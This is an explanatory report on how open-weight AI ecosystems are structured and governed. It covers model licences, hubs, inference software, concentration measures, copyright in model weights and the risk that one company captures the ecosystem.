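# Governance structures that keep open-weight AI ecosystems from being captured by one company

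## What an open-weight ecosystem is made of

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. Anyone with the weights can run the model without going through its developer, adapt it, and share the result. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing such models, hosted more than 3 million of them at the end of November 2026, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

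The ecosystem around open-weight models consists of the software that runs them, the file formats, the hosting sites, the modified versions and the people who depend on all of it. Much of it is free to use, but particular companies own the parts that everyone else needs. One of them could in principle capture the ecosystem, meaning that it could steer the whole for its own benefit while the others could neither overrule it nor realistically leave. Governance structures such as foundations, charters and elections determine who controls the shared parts. They might also include safety rules, such as an outside check before a developer publishes weights, which cannot be recalled. Capture became a practical concern in September 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face.

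### From a training run to a user's machine

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of an open language model into pre-training, post-training and reuse after release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took this fairly typical path. Pre-training costs the most. The developer feeds a very large body of text to a network and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that it predicts the text better. The result is a base model. The French company Mistral trained its Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

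Post-training uses sample answers, human ratings and filters against harmful output to turn the base model into something people can use. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on its earlier Kimi K3 and added reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) that the added training covered coding, 3D creation, financial research and long-running tasks.

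After training a model, the developer holds the weights, the training code and the training data. To run the model, a user needs only the weights and a description of how the parts of the network connect. A company can therefore give the finished model away and keep most of what is needed to make the next one.

The developer also decides when to release the weights and which features to keep for its paid service. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API before it published the weights in early November. Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Alibaba, the Chinese cloud and e-commerce group, published the weights of its largest Qwen3.8 model in August. According to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重*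 (2026), the paid version that Alibaba hosts runs on the same weights but has extra features for business use.

A licence comes with the weights and sets out what users may do with them. Some developers use a standard software licence. Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work if they keep its notices, as the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reported in *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次*. For their largest models, developers often write their own terms. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a licence named after the model, and Mistral wrote a custom one for Large 4. The Chinese company Z.ai has its own licence for GLM-5.3, though the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon came out under Apache 2.0 that same week in September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

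Moonshot distributes the weights of K3.1 Pro as Safetensors files, which contain arrays of numbers and a short index but no executable code. The older practice of saving weights as Python objects let a malicious file run code as it loaded. File size depends mostly on the number of weights and the bits used to store each one. Amazon's Ergo model, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they should fill 2.2 terabytes, and TrustList's *Ergo* page lists the download as 2.22 terabytes. Amazon also offers a version at roughly four bits per weight, which takes up 626 gigabytes.

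Engineers call this rounding quantisation. It usually reduces accuracy a little, but it can make a model small enough to run on a home computer. The 27 billion weights of Qwen3.8-27B take up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and around 14 at four bits, and 钛媒体 reported that the quantised model runs smoothly on consumer graphics cards. K3.1 Pro is too large to fit on one at any level of quantisation. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. This design saves computation but hardly any memory, because the next word may need a different set of weights.

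A hub stores model files, gives each model a page, counts downloads and lets visitors search. On Hugging Face, the hub where most of the big releases of 2026 appeared, including K3.1 Pro, Large 4 and Ergo, visitors can filter models by licence, file format and the program they want to use. ModelScope, a similar hub that belongs to Alibaba's cloud business, announced the large Qwen3.8 release.

**Inference software.** To run a model, a user needs a program that loads the weights and does the calculations. On a personal machine this might be Ollama, which *The state of open source AI models in 2025* (Clyburn, 2026) gives as an example of an engine for models from a public registry. Moonshot's page has instructions for Transformers, a library that Hugging Face develops, and for vLLM, which serves one model to many users at once. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*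 (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Amazon described vLLM and a rival, SGLang, as the most popular tools for running open-weight models.

The maintainers of a software library have some control over the ecosystem because the library needs code for each new model architecture. Moonshot's commands for Transformers include a setting that lets the library run program files from Moonshot's own repository. Amazon's commands for Ergo leave that setting out, which suggests that Transformers already contained the code for Ergo. A developer with a new design must either get the maintainers to accept its code into the library or ask users to trust code that comes straight from the developer.

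The software must also suit the chip. Huawei announced that its Ascend systems could run K3.1 Pro through SGLang and a version of vLLM for Huawei hardware. Mistral published a compressed version of Large 4 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as the German site KIberblick noted in *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Amazon tuned Ergo for its own chips.

**Derivative models** are modified versions of existing models. People fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own data, or they merge it with another model, compress it or convert it to another format, and many of them upload the result. Unsloth, a community account, specialises in compressed builds that are ready for fine-tuning. Large companies make derivatives too. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the American releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models, according to the Chinese financial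 site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which drew on Hugging Face's summer report.

Derivatives are hard to count. Alibaba told Bloomberg in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 of them (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Constellation Research quoted a Hugging Face figure for the same month of 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day. At that pace the total would have reached about 175,000 by the end of November, which is consistent with the figure of more than 170,000 in Hugging Face's autumn report. Alibaba's count may be higher because it included other hubs, or copies whose makers never declared a base model.

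### Open weights and open source

People often call all of these models "open source", but for most of them the label is wrong or at least disputed. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose without permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*). The developer must release the weights and code under open terms.

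The definition requires a developer to provide "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, but not to publish the data itself. The information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including any that it cannot share, and say where others can get the portion that is public or for sale.

Critics of this rule argue that data is to a model what source code is to a program. The weights encode statistical properties of the data, so without the data nobody can properly study or reproduce the model. Defenders answer that privacy, licensing or consent restrictions often prevent developers from publishing their data. Under a stricter rule, a hospital that trained a model on patient records could never call it open source, even if it released everything else. Smith and colleagues, who include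 a member of OSI's staff, describe the disagreement as unresolved.

The 2024 compromise serves people who adapt models better than people who audit them. Fine-tuning requires only the weights, so someone adapting a model can do a lot with the weights alone. An auditor who wants to find out whether the developer trained on the test questions, or whether a planted document taught the model a hidden behaviour, needs the training data itself rather than a description of it.

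A fully open model is one whose developer releases the weights, the training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it. The usual example is the Olmo series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Olmo leads an openness index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to AI World. AI World also calls Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron "credibly fully-open", but this is a looser use of the term, which means little until someone has checked what each developer published about its data.

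Many well-known models do not meet that standard. Meta released Llama 2's weights and architecture, but neither OSI nor the European Union recognises the model as open source. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and training methods of its R1 model but not the data. That put R1 in the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into three levels by the components their developers release. Ergo fails at an earlier step because its licence is not an open-source licence, as KIberblick points out in *Amazon Ergo* (2026).

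### How an open-source project runs

The software in this ecosystem has a longer history of shared control than the models do, and most ideas about governing the models come from that history. An ordinary open-source project keeps its code and a record of every change in an online repository. Anyone can propose a change, but only people with commit rights can accept it. Those who have commit rights and also publish releases are called maintainers. They may be volunteers or employees of a company that depends on the project, and large projects usually have both.

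Other easily overlooked assets sit outside the repository. Moonshot's page tells users to install vLLM by running "pip install vllm", which fetches whatever the holders of the name "vllm" last uploaded to the Python Package Index, a public library of software packages. A person with access to the project's account there could release code that the repository's reviewers never saw. The project's name and logo may be trademarked, in which case the owner can stop others from using them. Someone also pays for the web address. One company may hold all these assets, or several parties may. A foundation, a non-profit body that keeps such assets on behalf of a project, can take them over. Meta led the PyTorch library, which most of this software depends on, until it donated the project to the Linux Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation, which grew out of that donation, has also hosted vLLM since 2025.

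Relicensing a project means issuing its later versions under different terms, usually stricter ones. A company that owns all the copyright can do this at any time. When outsiders contribute code, companies often have them first sign an agreement that lets the company change the licence. Even without such an agreement, if the code is under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, the company can build a stricter-licensed product on top of the outsiders' work, provided it keeps their notices. The old versions normally stay available under the old terms.

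That is what makes a fork possible. Anyone may copy the last openly licensed version, history and all, and carry on independently. The people who do so get the code. They do not get the trademark, the release account or the web address, and they have to persuade maintainers and users to follow them. (Programmers also say "fork" for the working copy in which a contributor prepares a change. That happens every day and implies no quarrel.)

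A model's page on a hub resembles such a project, with its files, versions and discussion tab, but people use it differently. Linåker and colleagues cite research on Hugging Face which found that visitors mostly ask for documentation, support or wider access, and seldom contribute improvements. They would probably struggle to, because nobody can review changes to 2.8 trillion numbers line by line, as a reviewer can with a program. A few projects do build models the way programmers build software. Marin, for example, runs its model development through public code review on GitHub.

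### Who holds each layer

When Amazon (2026) launched Ergo, it compared the model with the leading open-weight rivals, including K3.1 Pro, Large 4 and Nvidia's 561-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. The table shows who controlled these releases and Qwen3.8 in December 2026, and who controlled the other layers they depend on.

| Layer | What its holder can decide | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The next version of a model | What to train, and whether and when to publish the weights | Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro), Alibaba (Qwen3.8), Mistral (Large 4), Nvidia (Nemotron 3 Ultra), Amazon (Ergo) |
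| Licence | The terms on new releases | The same developers; Moonshot AI, Mistral and Amazon wrote their own, while Alibaba used Apache 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B |
| Training data and code | Who else can rebuild or audit the model | Each developer; Ai2 publishes both for Olmo |
| Hub | Which models to list, rank or remove | Hugging Face, with Nvidia's purchase pending; Alibaba's cloud business for ModelScope |
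| Loading library | Which architectures work without extra code | Hugging Face (Transformers) |
| Inference server | Which models and chips run well | Maintainers of vLLM, under the PyTorch Foundation; maintainers of SGLang |
| File format | Changes to the specification | Safetensors began at Hugging Face and GGUF, common on home computers, in the llama.cpp project; anyone can write software that reads them |
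| Chips | Which hardware a release suits best | Nvidia, Huawei and Amazon, among others |
| Derivative models | What to change and where to upload it | Whoever makes them, within the base model's licence: Unsloth, AMD, Nvidia and a great many smaller accounts |

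## What it means for a company to capture an ecosystem

A company has captured an ecosystem when the other participants can neither overrule it nor leave without serious losses, even if it has never abused that position. For example, a firm might own the name, copyright and release account of a widely used library and have treated everyone fairly for ten years. If the others are unable to overrule it or leave, it has still captured the library, because the fair treatment lasts only as long as the firm's managers want it to.

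A company's power over an ecosystem comes from control points, which are assets that others need and one party can withhold or alter, such as a trademark, a licence, a model hub or a release account. A company may hold several control points in one layer of the ecosystem and none in another, so it makes sense to assess capture layer by layer.

A company's models can be popular without the company having captured the ecosystem. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and found that the share of their new derivatives built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Earlier leaders lost their leads quickly. Mistral's share peaked at 57% in December 2023, and Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 before falling to 11%. Developers were evidently able to switch to a different base model for their next project.

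Technical leadership can shift even faster. Xiaomi released a model called MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it handled 27.2% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many models. But switching models is unusually easy on OpenRouter, and it would be harder for a company that has fine-tuned a model and built a product around it.

A heavy sponsor pays for most of the work on a project and can gain influence by threatening to stop, but it can't necessarily decide what the project releases or under what name. A company with a dominant market share sells so much of a product that customers have few alternatives. This may give it a control point elsewhere, for example if most software runs best on its chips. A company with hardly any sales can also hold a control point, such as the account that publishes a widely installed package.

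### Exit, voice and three tests

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people respond to an organisation that serves them badly. Exit is when customers stop buying or members leave, and voice is when they complain to the management or some other authority. Someone who depends on a hub or a software library can exit by moving to another one or starting a fork. Voice covers everything from an angry comment to a vote.

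*Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) distinguishes affective voice, such as a comment, which tries to persuade whoever is in charge, from effective voice, such as a vote, which binds them through a known procedure. Having a procedure isn't enough if nobody can meet its conditions. In 2009 Facebook let its users vote on a policy change and promised to honour the result if 30% of active users, about 60 million people, took part, but only about 600,000 did. Reddit's moderators had no vote, but they forced out a chief executive by acting together. The site needed their labour, which gave them leverage that other communities can't count on having.

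Exit is difficult too. Frey and Schneider quote Nadia Eghbal, who writes about open-source communities: "Forking is a technical right. Socially, it's much harder to execute." The forks that followed licence changes have had mixed success. Hirschman recognised that exit also affects voice. A credible threat to leave can make an owner listen, but if the most capable critics leave first, those who stay have less chance of changing anything.

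These two checks, and what people need in order to use them, suggest three tests.

Others can overrule the company if they have a binding procedure for doing so and a realistic chance of succeeding. The procedure might rely on a board on which the company lacks a majority, or a charter it can't amend alone. A consultation the company may ignore doesn't count.

The more it costs users to leave a model hub, the worse its owner can treat them before they go. Suppose a laboratory would have to spend $200,000 to move its models, links and automated tests to another hub. The owner could impose new fees or restrictions that cost the laboratory $150,000, and staying would still be cheaper. If a good export tool cut the cost of moving to $10,000, leaving would be cheaper. The cost varies from one user to the next, so a hub could lose a few large customers while thousands of small ones still couldn't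 afford to move.

**Can users see what the company does?** The customers Hirschman describes respond to a decline they have noticed. If a hub quietly ranked its owner's models above better ones, users would have no particular reason to vote against the owner or leave.

A company that fails both of the first two tests has captured that layer. If it fails the third, the other two are less reliable, because people may have a vote or a way to leave but not know when to use it.

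### Why a low concentration score can mislead

Economists often measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each firm's share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares written as fractions, the index runs from nearly 0 for a market of very many tiny firms to 1 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight. A firm with a 70% share adds 0.49, while one with 10% adds 0.01. Regulators use percentages, so their scale runs to 10,000. The US Department of Justice's *Merger Guidelines* classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

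Alder and Birch are two invented software projects. In Alder, one firm makes 70% of the contributions and three others make 10% each, so the index is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. In Birch, five firms make 20% each, so the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. Regulators multiply the index by 10,000, which puts both projects above their line, at 5,200 and 2,000. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, about 1.9 for Alder and 5 for Birch. Birch looks much healthier, but the index covers only contributions and leaves out the fact that one of Birch's five firms owns the trademark.

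Now suppose a foundation holds Alder's name and release account, the code has a permissive licence, and each of the four firms has one vote. The three small firms can outvote the large one. If the large firm leaves, the project loses 70% of its labour and may stall. Some volunteer projects limit how many leadership seats one employer's staff may hold, partly for this reason. Alder is worryingly dependent on its main sponsor, but the sponsor hasn't captured it.

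The firm that owns Birch's trademark might demand that the software favour its own cloud service. The other four firms do 80% of the work and could refuse. The owner could then forbid them to publish under the project's name. They could fork the code, but only under a name customers didn't know. If users stayed with the familiar name, the owner would have captured the project despite its index of 0.20. The owner would be left with a trademark and a fifth of the workforce if users followed the developers instead. We can't predict which would happen from the low index or from the fact that one firm owns the trademark.

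The index doesn't reflect who owns the trademark because it is calculated here only from shares of contributions. Birch would score 0.20 whether a foundation held the name or the owner sold it to an outsider. The usual merger calculation also ignores the trademark. When firms with shares of *a* and *b* per cent merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, so a merger of two Birch firms would add 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points. A buyer with no share of the contributions would add none, even if it bought the firm that owned the trademark. A chipmaker's purchase of a hub may be close to this last case, so the index is a poor guide to the sale of Hugging Face.

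### How concentration moved on Hugging Face

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements of concentration among open models. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face, which gave the team access to its internal records. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one per user per day. Their main sample contained the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, which accounted for 97.6% of those downloads. For details such as training data, annotators examined the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week.

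The results depend on which downloads the team counted and which developers it credited. Old models collect huge numbers of downloads from automated software that nobody has updated, so for most comparisons the team counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. For trends over time, it also credited downloads of a derivative to the developer of its base model. Without that step, accounts that repackage other people's models would look like major developers.

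Concentration in model downloads fell, then started to rise again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together took 40–60% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues report that the HHI, the sum of squared shares, began at around 0.3 and 0.6 in 2021 "at the national and developer level". These two figures are probably reversed, because the United States had over 60% of downloads, which alone adds at least 0.36 to the national figure. In 2022 the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that hobbyists could adapt cheaply, brought in thousands of new contributors. The share of developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than half. Concentration rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of the downloads of recent models.

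That 14% is far below Qwen's share in Lambert and Brand's data, which was about 46% (942.1 million of 2.04 billion downloads) by March 2026. Longpre and colleagues included image, speech and classification models and removed repeated downloads. Lambert and Brand covered only prominent language models, counted every request for a file, and included seven more months of Qwen's growth. A company's share can therefore look modest or close to a majority, depending on how the analyst defines the market.

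In the original study, the 2,875 models that the annotators examined, about 0.15% of those on Hugging Face, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring review (2026) mistakenly attributes that share to the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the error. The examined models are still a tiny fraction of the total, but there are about 14 times as many of them as the review states.

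The study also found that downloads have shifted toward models whose training data outsiders cannot see. Models whose developers had both named their training data and made it available accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, but 39% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of downloads going to models with no information about their data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

Some of this fall may come from how the annotators classified derivatives. They judged each one only on the data its maker had added, so a compressed copy of a fully documented model counted as undisclosed. Compressed models grew from almost nothing to 12.2% of downloads, but even if every one of them had a well-documented base, counting them all as disclosed would raise the 2025 figure only to about 52%. The same rule can also overstate disclosure, because a model fine-tuned on public data counts as disclosed even when nobody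 outside the original company knows how it trained the base model. The decline looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Do open weights disperse power by themselves?

In July 2026 more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led the coalition, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*. The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own. They expect this to create competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. They also argue that customers who hold the weights control their own data and avoid dependence on a single provider.

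They don't claim that publishing weights is enough, and they also ask policymakers to expand access to computing power and invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. The stronger claim, that publishing weights spreads power by itself, relies on the same premises about access, competition and control.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West are the best-known critics of that claim. They argue that a few companies keep control of the computing power, data and platforms, so anyone who builds on an open model still depends on them. Openness can even strengthen these companies, because outsiders adopt their standards and improve their products for free. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a working paper by the three that calls computing costs a serious barrier to reusing even the most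 open systems. Smith and colleagues, who include Widder, made a similar case in 2026.

Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, agrees that companies open their models for strategic reasons but thinks others can still gain. Companies competing for technological leadership give away resources their rivals can learn from, even in partial releases. On this view, we can't infer much about who ends up with power from a company's selfish motive.

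The critics are right that few newcomers could afford the computing power for a training run like the one for Mistral's Large 4. NTIA noted in 2024 that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, while leading universities had hundreds. Running a model often takes far less computing power. The median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million parameters, which take up less than a gigabyte at 16 bits each, so an ordinary laptop can run it. The mean was 20.8 billion because a minority of users downloaded very large models.

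The access premise holds for people who use or adapt small models, but weakens as the models grow. Researchers have taken advantage of this access. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of the papers that used a single model family in 2026 had chosen an open-weight one. NTIA concluded that open weights were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, but could make the market for applications more competitive.

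The rapid change of leader from Mistral to Meta to Qwen supports the signatories, as does the growth of small developers in Longpre and colleagues' data. That growth appears even when derivatives are credited to the base model's developer, so re-uploads of other companies' work don't fully explain it. But the companies that took the lead could all pay for large training runs. A small group that can fine-tune Qwen and compete with Alibaba's applications may still be unable to train Qwen's successor. There is less competition in chips, since Hugging Face reports that most models are still optimised for Nvidia's processors, although support for AMD's is growing.

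The evidence on training data supports the critics. Most downloads in 2025 were of models whose training data outsiders could not fully obtain, so the original developers' choices became the defaults for everyone else. Fully open models such as Olmo avoid this problem, but developers who publish weights are not obliged to release the data.

**Platforms.** Smith and colleagues use PyTorch to show how a platform's owner can shape the designs and working methods that others adopt. Meta had already handed PyTorch to a foundation when they wrote, which shows that control over a platform can change without changing who publishes weights. The download study can't be used to measure how far one company dominates hubs, because all of its data came from Hugging Face and an HHI for hubs calculated from it would be 1 by construction. Lambert and Brand note that people also get models from ModelScope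 and from copies that cloud companies store, but nobody seems to have good figures for the total.

**Control.** The signatories are right that customers can run open weights wherever they like. Neither a developer nor a hub can take back a file that a customer has downloaded, so the customer can keep using the model without them, but only the version it already has. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so many users will soon want something newer. A hospital that uses a model to sort documents might keep the same copy for years, but a company that sells a coding assistant probably can't, and its next model still depends on which developers decide to publish their weights.

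## What licences protect and what they leave to the owner

A hospital that keeps the same copy of a model for years relies on the licence that came with it. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A licence gives permission in advance to anyone who meets its conditions, and the owner can't successfully sue people for doing what it allows.

### Why new terms normally reach only later versions

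If a company publishes version 4 of a program under Apache 2.0, everyone who receives a copy gets a perpetual, irrevocable licence to it. The company can delete version 4 from its website, but people who already have copies can keep using them and pass them to others, who get the same licence. If the company later moves the program to a stricter licence, the new terms apply only to version 5 and later versions.

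When the company fixes a security flaw in version 5, the fix comes under the new terms, so the people maintaining version 4 have to write their own. This takes more work each year as the two versions diverge. Users of software from Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis all had to choose between staying on an old version and accepting new terms after licence changes.

Apache 2.0 also leaves the name with the owner, because it lets others use the owner's trademarks only to describe where the work came from. Anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes their patent loses the patent permission the licence gave them.

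The MIT licence is much shorter and has no clause on how long the permission lasts. Some lawyers have therefore asked whether an owner could withdraw that permission, since US law sometimes lets people take back permission they gave for nothing. Users could answer that they gave something in return by keeping the required notices, or that they reasonably relied on the promise. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court recognised that open-source developers gain economically even when nobody pays them. That helps the users' argument, although the case wasn't about revocation.

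Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences, which let people build the code into closed products. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same licence and to supply the source code. Copyleft is a stronger check on companies, but it doesn't bind a company that owns all the copyright. That company doesn't need a licence to use its own work, so it can sell a closed edition of a GPL program while nobody else can.

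### Who has to agree to a change

Take an invented program of 100,000 lines. The company that runs it wrote 60,000 of them, and 300 outsiders wrote the other 40,000.

If the outsiders contributed under the GPL and signed nothing else, the company holds their 40,000 lines only on GPL terms. To sell a closed edition, it would have to get permission from all 300 people or replace their work. Under Apache 2.0, it could put the same lines into a closed product without asking anyone, as long as it kept the notices. It also wouldn't need permission under the GPL if the outsiders had signed a contributor licence agreement that let it choose new terms.

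Some contributor licence agreements transfer the copyright itself, while others leave it with the contributor and give the recipient a broad licence, often with a right to sublicense. Companies have ordinary reasons to want these agreements, such as proof that a contributor's employer doesn't own the code. The Linux kernel uses a lighter alternative, the Developer Certificate of Origin. Contributors certify that they have the right to submit the work under the project's existing licence, and they give the project's leaders no extra power to change that licence.

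Spreading the copyright this way makes useful licence changes difficult as well as harmful ones. In 2017 the volunteers behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, began writing to several hundred past contributors for permission to move to Apache 2.0. The first major release under the new licence came out in 2021. A contributor agreement would have avoided most of that work, but whether it's safe to sign one depends largely on who receives the rights, because a company can be sold along with every agreement it holds.

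This protection hardly exists for models. Outsiders rarely contribute to the weights of a commercial model, so its developer usually has no co-owners to consult. The developer is then in the same position as the sole owner of a GPL program, without having asked anyone to sign a contributor agreement.

### Does anyone own the weights?

All of this assumes that the owner has a copyright to license. Copyright clearly covers a model's code and documentation, but whether it covers the weights is unsettled.

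The argument against copyright in model weights is that copyright requires human creativity, whereas an optimisation program sets the weights and nobody chooses the individual numbers. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to protect a telephone directory's listings because hard work alone doesn't make something original. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author.

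Developers can reply that engineers make many creative choices about the data, the design and the training, and that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers. The comparison with software seems weak, because a compiler translates a program that somebody wrote, while the weights aren't a translation of any human-written text. A court might still take the selection of the data into account.

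European law has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment to assemble. In a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the European Court of Justice ruled that investment in creating data does not count towards this right, unlike investment in collecting data that already exists. Training a model seems closer to creating data than to collecting it, so the right may not help developers much.

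Without copyright or a similar right, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract. Meta asks people to accept its terms before they download Llama from Hugging Face, which may well form a contract. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who got the file from a friend may have agreed to nothing. This would matter little to the developer of an Apache-licensed model, whose users already have nearly every freedom, but more to a developer whose licence demands a fee from large hosting companies.

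The doubt about copyright weakens the owners' legal position, but it may not help the companies that restrictive licences target. These companies are large, have cautious lawyers and would make attractive defendants, so they will often pay or choose another model rather than test the question in court.

A developer also can't license rights that belong to someone else, so a generous licence wouldn't protect a user from a songwriter's claim. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. But that same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training.

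### Model licences compared

Western developers have moved towards standard licences, while several Chinese ones have added conditions to the licences for their largest models. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Google and Meta both switched to Apache 2.0 in 2026. Meta's older models remain under its own Llama licence. The table compares the standard licences with Llama 4's and with three sets of terms from 2026.

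| Licence | Who must get separate permission | Other terms | What the owner can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Nobody | Keep the notices | Terms of later versions |
| Llama 4 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Follow Meta's acceptable-use policy; display "Built with Llama" | Whether to license those companies at all |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosting and AI work-assistant businesses with more than $50 million in revenue over 12 months | Internal use is exempt from this rule | Price and terms of the separate licence |
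| MiniMax M3 | Businesses whose products using the model bring in more than $20 million a year | Smaller businesses send one notice; all commercial users display "Built with MiniMax M3"; no military use | Whether to authorise the larger businesses |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosting businesses with more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months, affiliates included | Keep the notices | Scope and method of a security review |

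The thresholds measure different things. Suppose a hosting company takes in $60 million a year, $15 million of it from products that use the model. It could offer Llama 4 or GLM-5.3 without asking anyone. For MiniMax M3 it would have to send an email and display the label, since only the $15 million counts. For Qwen3.8-Max it would need a separate licence, because its total revenue is above the limit.

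Meta's threshold is based on a company's size on the day Meta released the model. It restricted only a few companies that were already very large, and a startup that later reached 700 million users wouldn't need to ask for permission. The limits for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max apply to any consecutive 12 months, so a customer that needs no permission at first may need it later. Meta's licence also incorporates by reference an acceptable-use policy kept on Meta's website. If Meta edited the page, users might have to argue about which version bound them. For the multimodal Llama 4 models, the policy withholds the licence from individuals and companies based in the European Union.

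Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under the Apache 2.0 licence but gave the much larger Qwen3.8-Max a custom licence. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) describes the small model as a way to attract developers, who will have to pay or negotiate if their products outgrow it. This is eWeek's interpretation of Alibaba's motives, but the licence terms are consistent with it.

A related model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has stricter terms. Under the Qwen Community License 1.0, which a user copied onto the model's discussion page, any business that hosts the model for others or sells an "AI Work Assistant" needs a separate licence, however small its revenue. Qwen defines such an assistant as a product mainly for coding or office work and cites Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Alibaba appears to have restricted the kinds of business it wants for itself.

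Alibaba also decides what goes into the download. Its model card for the large model describes the released weights as text-only, with a reasoning mode that users can't turn off. The paid service accepts images, can answer without the reasoning step and has built-in tools. Even an Apache licence on the weights wouldn't have given users those features, because a licence covers only what the owner releases.

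Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, has changed its licence terms twice in 2026. M2.5, released in February, allowed commercial use but banned certain applications. MiniMax could end the licence of anyone who broke the terms, who would then have to delete the model. For M2.7, MiniMax banned all commercial use without written authorisation. After complaints, it settled on the revenue threshold for M3. In comments on the M3 release, users thanked the company for listening. Users' comments had persuaded MiniMax but did not bind it, so it could tighten the terms again for its next model. These changes would not have affected a business that stayed with M2.5 and kept to its terms.

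MiniMax's M3 licence does not clearly permit commercial use. Its opening sentence grants permission "for non-commercial purposes", and a later clause sets conditions for commercial use without explicitly permitting it. The sensible reading is that a business that meets the conditions may use the model commercially. The definition of commercial use is also broad enough that one commenter wondered whether it covers using the model to write commercial software, or only selling access to it. The licence has no criteria or deadline for authorising larger businesses, and no clause on revocation.

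Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and earlier versions under the MIT licence. For GLM-5.3, it kept most of the MIT wording but added one condition, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian consultancy noze. Very large hosting businesses must pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use. The condition exempts services that only relay requests to another host and products that build the model into specific features.

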